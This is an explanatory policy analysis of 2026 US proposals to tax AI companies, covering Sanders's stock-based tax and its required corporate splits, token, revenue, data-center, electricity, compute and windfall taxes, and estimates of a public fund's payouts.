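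The bill's text is ambiguous about whether those 700 shares include the 200 the company still owes. If they do, Treasury ends up with 1,500 shares, or 60 percent. But the bill adds the penalty "to the tax", which is 1,000 shares. On that reading, the company owes 1,700 shares in all, and Treasury gets 63 percent.

| Shares paid | Penalty | Treasury's total if the penalty includes the unpaid tax | Treasury's total if the penalty comes on top |
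|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | None | 1,000 (50%) | 1,000 (50%) |
| 999 | 501 | 1,500 (60%) | 1,501 (60%) |
| 800 | 700 | 1,500 (60%) | 1,700 (63%) |
| 0 | 1,500 | 1,500 (60%) | 2,500 (71%) |

The harsher reading fits the bill's wording better, and it gives a company that can't pay in full a reason to pay what it can. Under the milder reading, a company that pays nothing loses no more than a company that is one share short. The drafters probably still intended the milder reading, because a penalty based on 60 percent is an odd way to arrive at 71. An honest miscount would be expensive under either reading, although the bill places the penalty in a section of the tax code whose penalties generally do not apply to taxpayers who acted in good faith and had reasonable cause.

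The bill would charge a company $1 million for failing to file a return, though Leddy describes this as the penalty for failing to remit the tax. The charge would replace the usual penalty for not filing, which is 5 percent of the unpaid tax for each month, up to 25 percent. For a company that owed $5 billion in stock, the usual penalty could reach $1.25 billion. The much smaller charge would matter little in practice, because a company that files nothing has probably paid nothing either, and would also face the 60 percent penalty.

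Treasury could check companies' returns against purchase reports from large buyers. According to the summary published with the U.S. Senate bill, the reporting threshold is $25 million a year, before adjustment for inflation. Each buyer would also send the seller a statement of the total. Employers report wages in a similar way, sending forms to both their workers and the government. The system would work well for chip and data center companies, which sell to a few large customers. It would miss an AI company that earned $250 million from a million subscribers paying $250 a year each, unless the company also sold to big businesses with large AI bills.

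### Ninety days to split a company

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law, would make each covered company carry out the split between its AI business and the rest. The company would have 90 days from the law's enactment, or from the day it became covered. Afterwards, the AI company could not:

- run any other kind of business
- own part of a non-AI business, or lend to one
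- belong to an owner that is in another business
- share officers or directors with a non-AI company
- take part in a joint venture with a non-AI company

The tax would be due when the split was complete or when the 90 days ran out, whichever came first, so that a company could not postpone it by working slowly. But the tax applies only to "the separated entity", and a company that missed the deadline would not have one yet. The bill does not specify which entity Treasury would own half of until the split was complete.

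Alphabet would have great trouble separating its AI businesses from the rest. Its Gemini models, AI chips, cloud data centers and Waymo cars are clearly AI businesses under the bill. Search, YouTube and Android seem not to be, but Gemini writes the summaries at the top of many search results, and the same data centers can serve search, video and AI. If "activities related to" AI data centers include everything that runs inside one, almost all of Alphabet is an AI business, and Treasury would get half of nearly the whole company. On a narrower reading, Search and YouTube would become an independent company that bought its models and computing power from the AI company. A company that owns a search business could not keep the AI company as a subsidiary, so Alphabet would probably have to distribute one of the two to its shareholders.

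Microsoft has built its Copilot assistant into Word, Excel and Windows, so it would have to decide whether an Office subscription that includes Copilot is an AI product. It also owns a large stake in OpenAI. If Microsoft kept selling Office and Xbox, it could not keep that stake, because OpenAI would not be allowed an owner in another line of business. The shares would have to move to Microsoft's new AI company or to someone else.

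Taken literally, the rule on owners would shut most institutional investors out of the industry. The bill has no minimum stake, so a pension fund, a bank or an insurer that holds a few shares of an AI company is an owner engaged in another business. The drafters presumably meant parent companies. The ban on lending has the same problem, because an AI company that gives a hospital 30 days to pay an invoice is extending credit to a non-AI business.

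Large companies usually take far longer than 90 days to split up, and the bill has no provision for extending that deadline. AT&T agreed in January 1982 to give up its local telephone companies and took almost two years to do it. General Electric announced in November 2021 that it would divide into three companies and finished in April 2024. Each new company needs its own management, accounts and share of the debt, along with contracts for everything the companies used to share.

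The split would also give shareholders a reason to move value out of the AI company. After a spin-off, they would own all of the non-AI company but only half of the AI company, so $1 billion of profit would be worth $1 billion to them if the non-AI company earned it and $500 million if the AI company did. They would therefore gain if the AI company agreed to sell its models and computing power cheaply to the non-AI company. Treasury would become a shareholder only once the split was complete, and by then the old management could have signed such contracts for years ahead.

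### The proposal behind the bill

The bill grew out of an article by law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend of George Washington University and Sarah Polcz of the University of California, Davis. Polcz also helped draft the bill, according to UC Davis School of Law's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill Based on Professor Polcz's Research*. The article, *Sharing the Algorithm*, proposes a one-time tax that companies with generative AI would pay in stock. The tax is meant to address the use of copyrighted work without permission, job losses, discrimination by AI systems, and the concentration of wealth. The stock would give a share of the profits to the people whose work trained the models and to workers displaced by AI. It would also give the public a voice in company decisions, which Bearer-Friend and Polcz hope would make firms take biased systems more seriously.

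Avi-Yonah's *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms* (2026) treats the proposal mainly as a way to raise revenue for the public costs of AI, such as mass layoffs. A cash tax could also raise revenue, but Bearer-Friend and Polcz prefer stock, partly because an ordinary excise gives the public no say in how a company behaves and a high one could raise American companies' costs relative to their foreign competitors'.

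They also give practical reasons for collecting the tax in stock. A company can issue stock long before it has any profits to tax, and Amazon and Uber took years to become profitable. A tax paid in stock also reaches foreign owners. If Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund invests in an American AI company, the United States is in no position to impose a wealth tax on the fund, but issuing new shares to the American public shrinks the fund's stake along with every other existing shareholder's. Companies issue stock regularly, so paying in stock should take less paperwork than paying many other taxes. Bearer-Friend and Polcz contrast it with the corporate alternative minimum tax, which requires a third set of accounts.

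Bearer-Friend and Polcz leave open what kind of stock a company should hand over. One simple option is for the company to issue more of its existing kinds of stock. The other shareholders would help protect the public's investment, because they would want the same dividends and rising share price. But the public would get more control of some companies than others, depending on their share classes, and would also own part of their non-AI businesses.

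Alternatively, the company could put its AI into a separate entity and give the public a stake in that. The public would own only AI, but there might be no outside shareholders to notice if the parent drained the entity's profits, and the stake might be impossible to sell. The law could also create a new kind of share with fixed terms, such as a set number of board seats or a percentage of profits. Partnerships and other kinds of company would need a different version.

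S. 4825 uses copies of the existing shares and deals with non-AI businesses by breaking companies up. The breakups are more drastic than anything in the article, under which a separate AI entity could have stayed under its old parent company.

The bill departs further from the article on the size of the stake. Bearer-Friend and Polcz "do not envision a controlling interest". They wanted a one-time tax because even a low annual rate could eventually add up to control. They call the exact rate a largely political question, though they want it high enough to give the public a real voice and low enough to keep private investors. The bill's match on later share issues doesn't build up control in the way they feared, since it only keeps an existing stake from shrinking, but that stake is already half the company. The bill also taxes chipmakers and data-center operators directly, whereas the article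 would tax a supplier only if enough of its revenue came from companies already designated as AI firms.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz have nevertheless embraced the bill. In May 2026, a month before Sanders introduced it, *Let the Public Share in the Rewards of Artificial Intelligence* (Bearer-Friend and Polcz, 2026) still called for "partial public ownership" of systemically important AI firms. By August, *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* (Polcz and Bearer-Friend, 2026) presented the bill as an application of their framework. They have also changed their view of what to do with the shares. The original article would keep them off the market and let the public fund borrow against them. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, they now argue that a 50 percent stake is large enough for the fund to sell shares regularly without losing its influence.

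### Valuation, partnerships and unusual shares

One advantage of collecting shares is that nobody has to value the company first. If the government wanted half of a private company's value in cash, the owners might value the company at $6 billion and Treasury at $14 billion. The tax would be $3 billion or $7 billion, and the two sides could spend years in court over the difference. If the tax were paid in shares, a company with 1,000 shares would issue 1,000 new ones to the government, whatever the company was worth. A company can also pay in shares when it has no cash. Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company, settled a class action in 2025 by giving the people who sued a 23 percent stake, as Bearer-Friend and Polcz note.

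The government would have to value the shares again once it owns them, because the fund's yearly payout depends on its market value. For companies not on a stock exchange, Treasury could use the latest transaction price, an appraisal or another reasonable method, and would have to update the value at least once a year. Applying the latest transaction price to every share can overstate a company's value, because investors in private companies usually buy preferred shares, which entitle them to get their money back before other owners if someone buys the company.

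Preferred shares can also make the tax fall unevenly, instead of halving what every shareholder gets. For example, a company's investors might have preferred shares with a right to the first $2 billion from any sale, while founders and staff have common shares. If the company sells for $3 billion without the tax, the investors take $2 billion and the founders and staff share $1 billion. With the tax, Treasury has its own copy of the preferred shares and, unless regulations prevent it, its own right to $2 billion. The two claims add up to $4 billion, more than the sale raised, so investors and Treasury get $1.5 billion each and the founders and staff get nothing.

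Preferred shares usually turn into common shares when a company lists on a stock exchange. The bill does not say whether that counts as issuing new stock. If it does, Treasury could receive matching common shares when investors convert theirs, on top of the preferred shares it already has, and end up with well over half of the company's stock. Bearer-Friend and Polcz report that OpenAI and Anthropic have both announced plans to go public, so the question would come up quickly. Anthropic has a special class of stock that has no financial value but lets an independent trust elect directors. Under the class-by-class rule, Treasury would get as many of those shares as the trust has.

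The bill combines a corporate group's receipts to decide who is covered, but it taxes the companies in the group separately. If an AI company owns all of an AI subsidiary, both could owe half their shares. Treasury would then own half of the subsidiary directly and another quarter through its half of the parent, for a total of 75 percent. Nothing in the bill's text prevents this, though regulations could.

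Partnerships often have no shares to copy. A pension fund and a developer might build a data center together, where the fund puts in most of the money and the developer runs the site in return for a fifth of the profits. To match each partner's interest exactly, Treasury would need a copy of the developer's interest too, though presumably without the job of running the site or any liability for its debts. The bill defines the equity in a partnership as "any capital or profits interest". A capital interest includes a claim on what the partnership already owns, while a profits interest covers only what it earns from then on. For limited liability companies, Bearer-Friend and Polcz recognize that the law would have to specify how to divide profits and losses.

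Another advantage they cite is that a tax paid in shares can reach tax-exempt organizations. S. 4825 would reach them only through their for-profit subsidiaries. The tax is half of a company's stock, and a nonprofit corporation usually has none, so one that sold $300 million of AI services a year would be over the threshold but owe nothing.

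## How would a tax paid in cash work?

The amount due under a cash tax is a rate multiplied by something that Treasury can measure every year. The 2026 proposals would tax what customers pay for AI, the tokens that models handle, the receipts and electricity use of data centers, and the profits of AI companies. Researchers have also considered taxing computation. A cash tax could apply even to a nonprofit with no stock to hand over, because the nonprofit would still have sales and use electricity.

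### AI revenue and token value

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), or H.R. 10044, would tax AI companies on their tokens or their revenue, whichever results in the larger tax. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced it on August 6. PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary from a service that tracks legislation, lists the two amounts as 2 percent of the fair market value of the tokens a company processed during the year and 3 percent of what customers paid it for AI services, plus certain dealings with affiliated companies.

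If a company sells every token at its list price, the two bases are equal, so the 3 percent rate produces more tax. The token calculation determines the tax only when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue. At exactly that ratio, 2 percent of $150 in tokens and 3 percent of $100 in revenue both come to $3. Token value could exceed that threshold at a company with a popular free chatbot, or one whose own staff use its models heavily.

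The token calculation also makes it harder to hide AI revenue inside other products. Suppose a software company sells an office suite with a built-in AI assistant for $30 a month and attributes only $1 of that to AI. The revenue tax is 3 cents. But if the average subscriber uses tokens that would cost $10 at market prices, the token tax is 20 cents.

Market value is easy to find for a model with a public price list. A model that a lab keeps for its own researchers has no price, so Treasury would have to use the price of the most similar model on sale. The tax base also depends on how "processed" is defined. Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) describes the base as the tokens that companies "sell", which would exclude free and internal use, and the token calculation would then rarely matter. The definition also determines whether training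 is taxable, because training a model processes trillions of tokens that nobody buys.

The 2 and 3 percent rates apply while unemployment is at or below 5 percent, and both rise by formula above that level. The bill uses a measure called U-4, which adds people who have given up looking for work to the usual count of the unemployed and is normally a few tenths of a point above the headline rate. The rates rise regardless of what causes the unemployment. A banking crisis that pushed U-4 to 9 percent would raise the tax on AI companies even if they had displaced no workers, although Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency. AI could also hold down wages or push older workers into early retirement without changing U-4.

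The tax would fall on companies that develop large foundation models, meaning general-purpose models that others can build on, and on companies that sell access to these models or modify them. Some research and nonprofit uses would be exempt. Because developers and sellers would both owe the tax, it might apply twice to the same tokens. If a lab sells $100 million of model access to a cloud company, and the cloud company resells it for $120 million, each might owe 3 percent of its own receipts. Together they would pay $6.6 million, or 5.5 percent of what the final customers spent, unless Treasury's rules gave the cloud company credit for the lab's payment.

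Open-weight models often have no seller to tax. Casar's office explains that a company using such a model to reduce workforce costs would owe the tax instead. That test is difficult to apply. An insurer that dismisses 200 claims handlers and installs a downloaded model clearly meets it, but a growing insurer that installs the same model instead of hiring 200 more handlers might argue that it hasn't reduced its workforce costs.

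Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested a similar rate for his own industry. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that he suggested a 3 percent federal tax on the revenue companies earn when people use their models. Amodei said the tax was against his economic interest but a "reasonable solution to the problem." Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company would be willing to pay 10 percent on the AI tokens it uses.

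Part of the appeal of taxing tokens is the comparison with wages. OnLabor, a labor-law blog, describes the price of a token as the "wage paid for machine labor". A token tax would replace some of the payroll tax that governments lose when employers automate, though a rate of 2 or 3 percent is far below the 7.65 percent American employers pay on most wages.

### Collecting a token tax

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a token tax that would be a percentage of the price and go to the country where the customer is. If someone in Argentina used a model that runs in Oregon, Argentina would collect the tax, and the developer couldn't avoid it by moving its servers. Smaller AI companies would be exempt. Because the companies that would owe the tax also count the tokens, the paper proposes a procedure for checking their counts.

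Many developers run their models in cloud companies' data centers. Irwin and colleagues would have the cloud company act as an intermediary between the developer and the tax authority. Cloud companies already record how much computing each customer uses and whether it is for training a model or running one. They would also keep token records, which the tax authority could compare with the developer's own reports. This is a "black-box" audit because the auditor sees the model's inputs and outputs but not how it works.

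A developer could still understate its tokens in several ways. The same text can be split into tokens in more than one valid way, so the developer could report the split with the fewest. It could run an expensive model and report a cheaper one. Models that reason before they answer can also generate thousands of tokens that an outside auditor never sees.

If the black-box audit fails, the cloud company would apply a standard charge. Irwin and colleagues take the idea from Norway, which taxes oil companies on an official "norm price" for crude rather than the price they report. For AI, regulators would calculate the average number of tokens in a typical use of each kind of model. If the average for a coding model is 3,000 tokens and a developer reports only 1,000, the auditor would tax the developer on 3,000. Regulators would need separate norms for different languages, since the same sentence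 can take many more tokens in one language than in another. They would also have to update the norms often as models changed, and the charge would be too high for a developer whose model really gives shorter answers.

The last resort is a "white-box" audit, in which the developer shows outside auditors how the model generated its output. Developers would resist this because it could expose trade secrets. But Irwin and colleagues concede that the first two methods are unsolved and that auditors would need white-box access today. They still rate the token tax high on auditability in their table of robot taxes, which seems premature.

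The procedure is also weaker when the developer is its own cloud company, as when Google runs its Gemini models in its own data centers. Irwin and colleagues would put the same duties on the combined company, so the first audit would no longer have independent records to rely on.

A tax authority may not need to count tokens for every sale if the tax is a percentage of what customers pay. It can start from the invoices, as it does with a sales tax. A 10 percent tax on a $1 million invoice is $100,000, however many tokens the invoice covers. Counting tokens matters more when there is no invoice for them, as with free chatbots and flat-rate subscriptions.

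Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumers and exempt business customers, to avoid distorting AI development. This exemption is awkward because businesses usually pay by the token, while consumers tend to pay a flat monthly fee. It also fits poorly with the comparison to wages, since an employer that replaces a clerk with AI is a business customer and would pay no token tax on the replacement.

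A company that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines escapes the tax entirely, because it has no token bill and no cloud company to keep records. Casar's rule would make these companies liable, but Treasury would need a way to find them. Irwin and colleagues suggest that researchers look into an international registry of advanced chips and monitoring built into the hardware.

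### Data-center receipts

Senator Ron Wyden has proposed an excise tax on data centers' revenue. His draft bill, released on October 23 with the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026), would also end several tax breaks for data centers, including the immediate write-off of equipment. According to Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026), the draft leaves the rate "to be determined" but would charge data centers more if they serve hyperscalers, the few companies with very large cloud operations. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona has proposed a rate of 10 percent.

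Most of the details come from an August white paper, Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), which called for a "low single-digit rate". The company that operates a data center and can sell its services would owe the tax, even if another company owns the building. An AI lab that rents all its computing would therefore owe nothing, although the operator might charge it more.

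The tax would apply to a data center whether or not it runs AI, so nobody would have to decide which computing counts as AI. The white paper proposes exemptions for internet infrastructure, for the small in-house data centers of companies that don't sell AI or cloud services, and for small local operators that don't sell to hyperscalers. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson complain in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment* that the white paper doesn't define "internet infrastructure" or "small."

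Older equipment would mostly be exempt too. If a data center had $1 million of assets from 2023 and $4 million from 2025, its tax would fall by 20 percent. The largest companies would not get this reduction.

Measuring receipts is straightforward when a cloud company rents computing to unrelated customers. But a company that builds a data center and uses it only for its own AI has no receipts from it, and two companies that own parts of each other could agree on an artificially low price. The white paper's solution is a minimum figure based on the data center's costs. This minimum would be the year's rent, wages and electricity plus part of the cost of the buildings and equipment, with a markup for profit added to the total. The operator would owe tax on this minimum or on its actual receipts, whichever was larger.

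The minimum would apply only to the largest companies. The white paper gives two possible thresholds. The minimum could apply to any operator with more than $25 billion of data-center assets. It could also apply to any data center that sells more than half its services to one customer, if that customer spends at least $2 billion a year on data centers. The second rule would stop a hyperscaler from avoiding the minimum by having a smaller company own and run its data centers.

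The tax would depend on where the data center is, whereas Irwin and colleagues' token tax depends on where the customer is. An American data center would owe tax on work for a customer in Argentina, while a developer that trained its models in Norway would owe nothing. The white paper leaves open how to treat foreign data centers that serve Americans, but it would tax data centers in space on any services to American customers.

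Two other senators would tie payments to data centers in different ways. Under the RECLAIM Act, from Ohio Republican Bernie Moreno, a large AI data center would pay federal tax equal to 100 percent of the incentives it received from state and local governments, according to Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026). If a county forgave $40 million in property tax, the company would owe the federal government $40 million. The tax would collect nothing if states and counties stopped offering incentives, which may be its aim. The U.S. Senate's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act* (2026), from Mark Warner of Virginia, has a funding mechanism tied to AI infrastructure, and its purpose clause includes an explicit preference for this over taxing the use of AI.

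### Electricity

Electricity is the easiest base to measure, because utilities already meter it. The *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026* (H.R. 10102), which Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon introduced in August, would charge data centers 1 cent per kilowatt-hour they use. It would apply to any facility that primarily contains computing equipment and has a capacity or peak load above 1 megawatt. That threshold is low compared with the 20 megawatts in one of S. 4825's tests for an AI data center.

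Only facilities above the 1-megawatt threshold owe the tax, but they owe it on all the electricity they use, including the first megawatt. A facility that runs at exactly 1 megawatt all year uses 8.76 million kilowatt-hours and owes nothing. At 1.1 megawatts, it would use 9.64 million kilowatt-hours and owe about $96,000. This is a notch like the one in S. 4825, but crossing it would cost a company little.

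The bill taxes the electricity a data center uses, including for cooling, regardless of its source. A company therefore could not avoid the tax by building its own gas turbines, though their power could be harder to measure accurately than power from a utility. The bill imposes the tax "on each data center" without naming the owner, the operator or the tenants, who may be different companies, so Treasury would have to decide who must send in the payment.

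A flat rate is also the same regardless of when and where a data center uses power, and whether that power comes from a solar farm or a coal plant. Yet an hour of heavy use on a hot evening in a crowded part of the grid can cost other customers far more than the same use at night in a region with power to spare.

Senator Elizabeth Warren also wants an excise tax tied to data centers' energy use, although she has not named a rate. *Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI data centers as power bills climb* (Jacobs) gives her principle as "the bigger the data center, the more they pay." Any charge per kilowatt-hour would do that. If she means that larger data centers should pay a higher rate, the law would need a rule against splitting them up to reduce the tax. Suppose the rate was 1 cent per kilowatt-hour on the first 100 megawatts and 2 cents above that. A data center running at 300 megawatts all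 year would owe about $44 million, while three separate data centers running at 100 megawatts each would owe about $26 million in total.

A government could tax both electricity and receipts. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, supports Wyden's excise tax and has asked his staff to consider adding an excise tax on data centers' energy consumption.

### Computing power

According to Gordon and Patel, policymakers have proposed taxing, among other things, the computing power used to build or run AI models. A tax on training compute would charge a developer for each arithmetic operation it used to train its models. Training takes so many operations that the rate would need to be set per trillions of operations or more. At $1 per 10^19 operations, for example, a model that took 10^26 operations to train would owe $10 million.

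The EU AI Act and S. 4825 already use training compute as a threshold, but a tax would require a more accurate count. A regulator applying a threshold only has to know whether a model is above or below it, whereas a 20 percent error in the count would make the tax owed wrong by 20 percent. The law would also have to specify whether to include failed training runs and small experiments. Precision is another complication, because chips can do less precise arithmetic at a lower cost per operation. A developer that switched to less precise numbers could spend less on each operation but would owe the same tax on it.

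The cloud company could count the operations, as in the token tax, or estimate them from the number of chips and how long they ran. Taxing the chips themselves would be simpler. Ramzanali lists taxes on computer equipment and tariffs on AI chips, which governments could collect from data-center operators or importers. But a tax on chips is the same whether they are used to train a frontier model, used to serve advertisements or left idle.

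A tax on training alone would encourage developers to get more out of models after training, such as by letting them reason for longer before answering. A tax on all AI computation would cover that use too. Irwin and colleagues accept that such a tax might be easier to audit than a token tax, but object that it tracks economic value poorly. In their example, a developer improves a model so that it writes the code for the same website with half as many operations. The compute tax falls by half, although the code is worth as much as before. They argue that a token tax would stay the same because the code is still 1,000 tokens long.

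Unlike a fixed charge per token, the tax that Irwin and colleagues propose is a percentage of the price, so it would fall with the price if competition forced the developer to pass on its savings.

### Profit above a normal return

A company owes taxes on revenue, tokens, electricity and computing whether or not it makes money. Lautz and colleagues at the Tax Foundation calculate that a 4 percent tax on receipts can take 40 percent or 200 percent of a company's profit. A company with $100 in sales would owe $4, which is 40 percent of its $10 profit if its costs are $90, or 200 percent of its $2 profit if its costs are $98.

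A windfall tax applies only to economic rent, the profit above a normal return, so the government first has to decide what return is normal and how much the company has invested. If investors put in $50 billion and a normal return is 10 percent, the first $5 billion of annual profit is exempt. At 15 percent the exemption would be $7.5 billion, and companies in a risky business would argue for a higher figure.

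Another method avoids the need to choose a normal return. The government lets a company deduct its whole investment at once and then taxes everything the investment earns. Suppose the tax rate is 40 percent, the normal return is 10 percent, and a company invests $100. The deduction saves it $40 in tax. If the investment returns $110 a year later, the tax is $44, which is what the $40 would have grown to at 10 percent interest, so the tax has cost the company nothing. If the investment returns $130, the tax is $52, and the extra $8 is 40 percent of the $20 above the normal return. This works only if the company has other profits to deduct the $100 from, or if the government pays it the $40. Wyden's package would instead stop data centers from deducting the full cost of equipment immediately.

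The leading labs are still losing money, and the large profits are at other companies in the industry. Ramzanali names Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, which sell AI infrastructure or products that distribute AI, and reports that they received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. The revenue from a windfall tax on "AI companies" would depend heavily on whether the law counted these five as AI companies.

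Profits are also easier to move than sales. Irwin and colleagues note that AI companies can transfer their intellectual property to affiliates in low-tax countries. If a developer's Irish affiliate owned its models, the American company could pay the affiliate $5 billion a year to use them and report $5 billion less profit in the United States. A tax on the American company's receipts would stay the same because the company could not deduct the payment.

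### Kelly's three taxes

Senator Mark Kelly's bill for an AI Horizon Fund, introduced in September, combines several tax bases. According to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026), the largest technology companies would pay taxes on their digital advertising revenue, AI usage "based on generated data", and the "excess profits" of AI firms. The article doesn't give the tax rates.

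The tax on advertising is the easiest to collect and has the least to do with AI. Google and Meta would owe it on ordinary search and social media ads, while a lab that sold only subscriptions would owe nothing. For Kelly's original 2025 plan, his office's *Kelly Releases AI for America, a Roadmap for Lasting Leadership* mentions a narrower levy on the profits from advertising tools that use AI. It also raises the possibility of charging companies for their large-scale use of power, water and land, a charge that is not among the three taxes in the bill.

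The usage tax resembles a token tax, but the amount owed depends on how the government measures "generated data". If it counts bytes, a thousand words of text come to about 6 kilobytes, while a minute of high-definition video can exceed 50 megabytes, so the tax on the video would be more than 8,000 times as high. A tax on output alone would also leave most of the computation untaxed when a lawyer gives a model a thousand-page contract and asks for a one-line answer.

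### One developer under each tax

To compare the taxes, imagine an American AI developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, all from customers in the United States, with $15 billion from businesses and $5 billion from consumers. Its paid tokens are worth $20 billion at list prices, and free users and its own staff use another $12 billion worth. It owns data centers that cost $30 billion, all built since 2024, which use 5 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity a year. It uses 10^27 operations a year for training. Investors have put in $50 billion, and the company loses $2 billion a year.

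Some of the proposals need an assumed rate or method. For Wyden's tax, the calculation assumes a 3 percent rate and a minimum that includes a fifth of the data centers' cost each year, or $6 billion. Adding $2 billion in running costs and a 10 percent markup brings the minimum to $8.8 billion. Gallego's figure assumes that his tax would treat in-house computing the same way. The rates for the consumer token tax, the compute tax and the windfall tax are also only illustrative.

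In the last column, the developer's models have become cheaper to run, so it has doubled its paid sales with the same data centers, electricity, training, and free and internal use. It now makes a profit of $12 billion.

| Tax | Calculation | Tax on $20 billion in revenue | Tax on $40 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 10044 | Larger of 2% of token value and 3% of revenue | $640 million | $1.2 billion |
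| Amodei's suggestion | 3% of revenue | $600 million | $1.2 billion |
| Token tax on consumers only | 10% of consumer sales | $500 million | $1 billion |
| Wyden | 3% of minimum receipts | $264 million | $264 million |
| Gallego | 10% of the same receipts | $880 million | $880 million |
| H.R. 10102 | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | $50 million | $50 million |
| Training compute | $1 per 10^19 operations | $100 million | $100 million |
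| Windfall profits | 40% of profit above a 10% return | Nothing | $2.8 billion |

At first, the token calculation in H.R. 10044 gives a slightly higher tax than the revenue calculation because it counts the developer's free and internal use. Once paid sales double, the revenue calculation gives the higher tax. The windfall tax goes from the smallest to the largest, before any deduction for earlier losses.

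The choice of tax base can matter more than the rate. To collect the same $600 million as Amodei's 3 percent tax, the electricity tax would have to rise to 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, more than many large users pay for the power itself.

If the developer rented its data centers instead, the operators would owe Wyden's tax and probably the electricity tax. The developer would still owe the taxes on its revenue and tokens. The compute tax could fall on either, depending on how the law was written.

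### Training, internal use and sales

The developer might also stop selling AI and use its models only for its own research. Amodei's tax and the token tax on consumers would then collect nothing, and H.R. 10044 would collect something only if it counted tokens for internal use. The electricity tax would collect the same amount as long as the data centers stayed busy, and Wyden's minimum receipts would keep his tax at about $264 million. These differences matter if a government is worried about what the most capable models can do, because a developer could keep such a model to itself for months before selling access to it.

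A tax on electricity covers training and internal use, but a meter measures only how much power is used, so the tax also applies to computing unrelated to AI risk, such as storing a hospital's patient records, as well as to a dangerous training run. Training compute is the only base here that applies specifically to developing models, but taxing it misses everything that happens after training.

| Base | Ease of measurement | Training | Internal use | Sales |
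|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI revenue | Easy for separate products, hard for bundles | No | Only some dealings with affiliates | Yes |
| Token value in H.R. 10044 | Hard without a market price | Only if training tokens count | Only if unsold tokens count | Yes |
| Consumer token sales | Fairly easy from invoices, hard for flat-rate plans | No | No | Consumers only |
| Data-center receipts | Easy for rented computing, needs a formula for in-house use | Yes, in American data centers | Yes, if the minimum applies | Only through the computing they require |
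| Electricity | Easy, especially with a utility meter | Yes, in American data centers | Yes | Only through the electricity they require |
| Training compute | Moderate, from chip and cloud records | Yes | No | No |
| Profit above a normal return | Hard | No, it is a deductible cost | No | Yes, if profitable enough |
| Generated data | Depends on the unit | Probably not | Depends on the definition | Yes |
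| Digital advertising revenue | Fairly easy | No | No | Advertising only |

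## How much would the tax raise, and what would it pay for?

Bernie Sanders's Senate office estimates that S. 4825 would give the public $7 trillion in shares, enough to send everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. The cash taxes that other lawmakers have proposed would probably raise a few billion dollars a year, or less than $30 a person.

### The $7 trillion fund

The payment would come from drawing 5 percent of the fund each year, or $350 billion. Columbia Gorge News divides that by the US population to get about $1,045 per person.

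If a 50 percent stake in the covered companies is worth $7 trillion, the companies are worth $14 trillion in total. Sanders's office has not listed the companies or explained its method, but other estimates allow a rough check. Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit* puts the combined value of Alphabet, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI at about $7.7 trillion, so a 50 percent stake in those four would be worth about $3.85 trillion. The Fulcrum estimates that a 5 percent stake in those four plus Microsoft and Nvidia would be worth around $800 billion, so a 50 percent stake in all six would be worth about $8 trillion.

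Sanders's figure is therefore about right if Treasury gets half of everything those companies own. But the bill would tax only their AI businesses. If a third of the $14 trillion ended up in non-AI companies after the required split, the fund would be worth $4.7 trillion and the payment would be about $700. Adding Amazon, SpaceX and dozens of smaller companies would raise the payment again.

The estimate also uses share prices from before the tax, but investors might pay less for a company whose largest owner has goals besides profit. If that lowered share prices by 30 percent, a $7 trillion fund would be worth $4.9 trillion and would pay about $730 a person.

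Valuations of private companies are especially uncertain. According to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in March, sought $1.4 trillion in its next round, and accepted $1.25 trillion in November. Investors had put in $11 billion by then, for less than 1 percent of the company. Under S. 4825, Treasury could use the price of that small purchase to value its half of OpenAI at $625 billion, although it could not sell that much stock at that price.

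The government's stake in the chipmaker Intel shows how fast such a holding can gain and lose value. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* reports that the government's $8.9 billion investment rose to as much as $61 billion and then fell to roughly $41 billion within weeks.

To smooth out such swings, S. 4825 bases the 5 percent on the average of the fund's month-end values over the fiscal year. A crash that lasted longer than a year would still reduce the payment in proportion to the fund's loss. Alaska, which runs the best-known American fund of this kind, averages over five years. The bill's method also means nobody could know the exact amount available for a year until that year ended.

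### Where the cash would come from

Sanders's office describes the bill as a guarantee that everyone will benefit, but the Senate text only authorizes Congress to spend the 5 percent and does not include the $1,000 figure. Congress would still have to pass a law to release the money, and could choose to spend it on health care, education, housing or the environment instead of checks.

The fund would also need cash, but it would start with only shares. For the fund to get $350 billion a year from dividends alone, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion, since private shareholders would receive as much as Treasury. Large technology companies usually pay annual dividends worth less than 1 percent of their market value, and Amazon has never paid one. At 1 percent, a $7 trillion fund would receive $70 billion a year, or about $209 a person.

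Munis (2026) points out in *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’* that OpenAI and Anthropic are not profitable. A company that loses money can pay a dividend only with what it has raised from investors or lenders. When reporters asked Sanders what would happen if the labs stayed unprofitable, he answered, "We will see what happens." He added that the public could not lose money, because it would get the shares for free. That is true of the shares, but a family that relied on the payment would still be worse off if it stopped.

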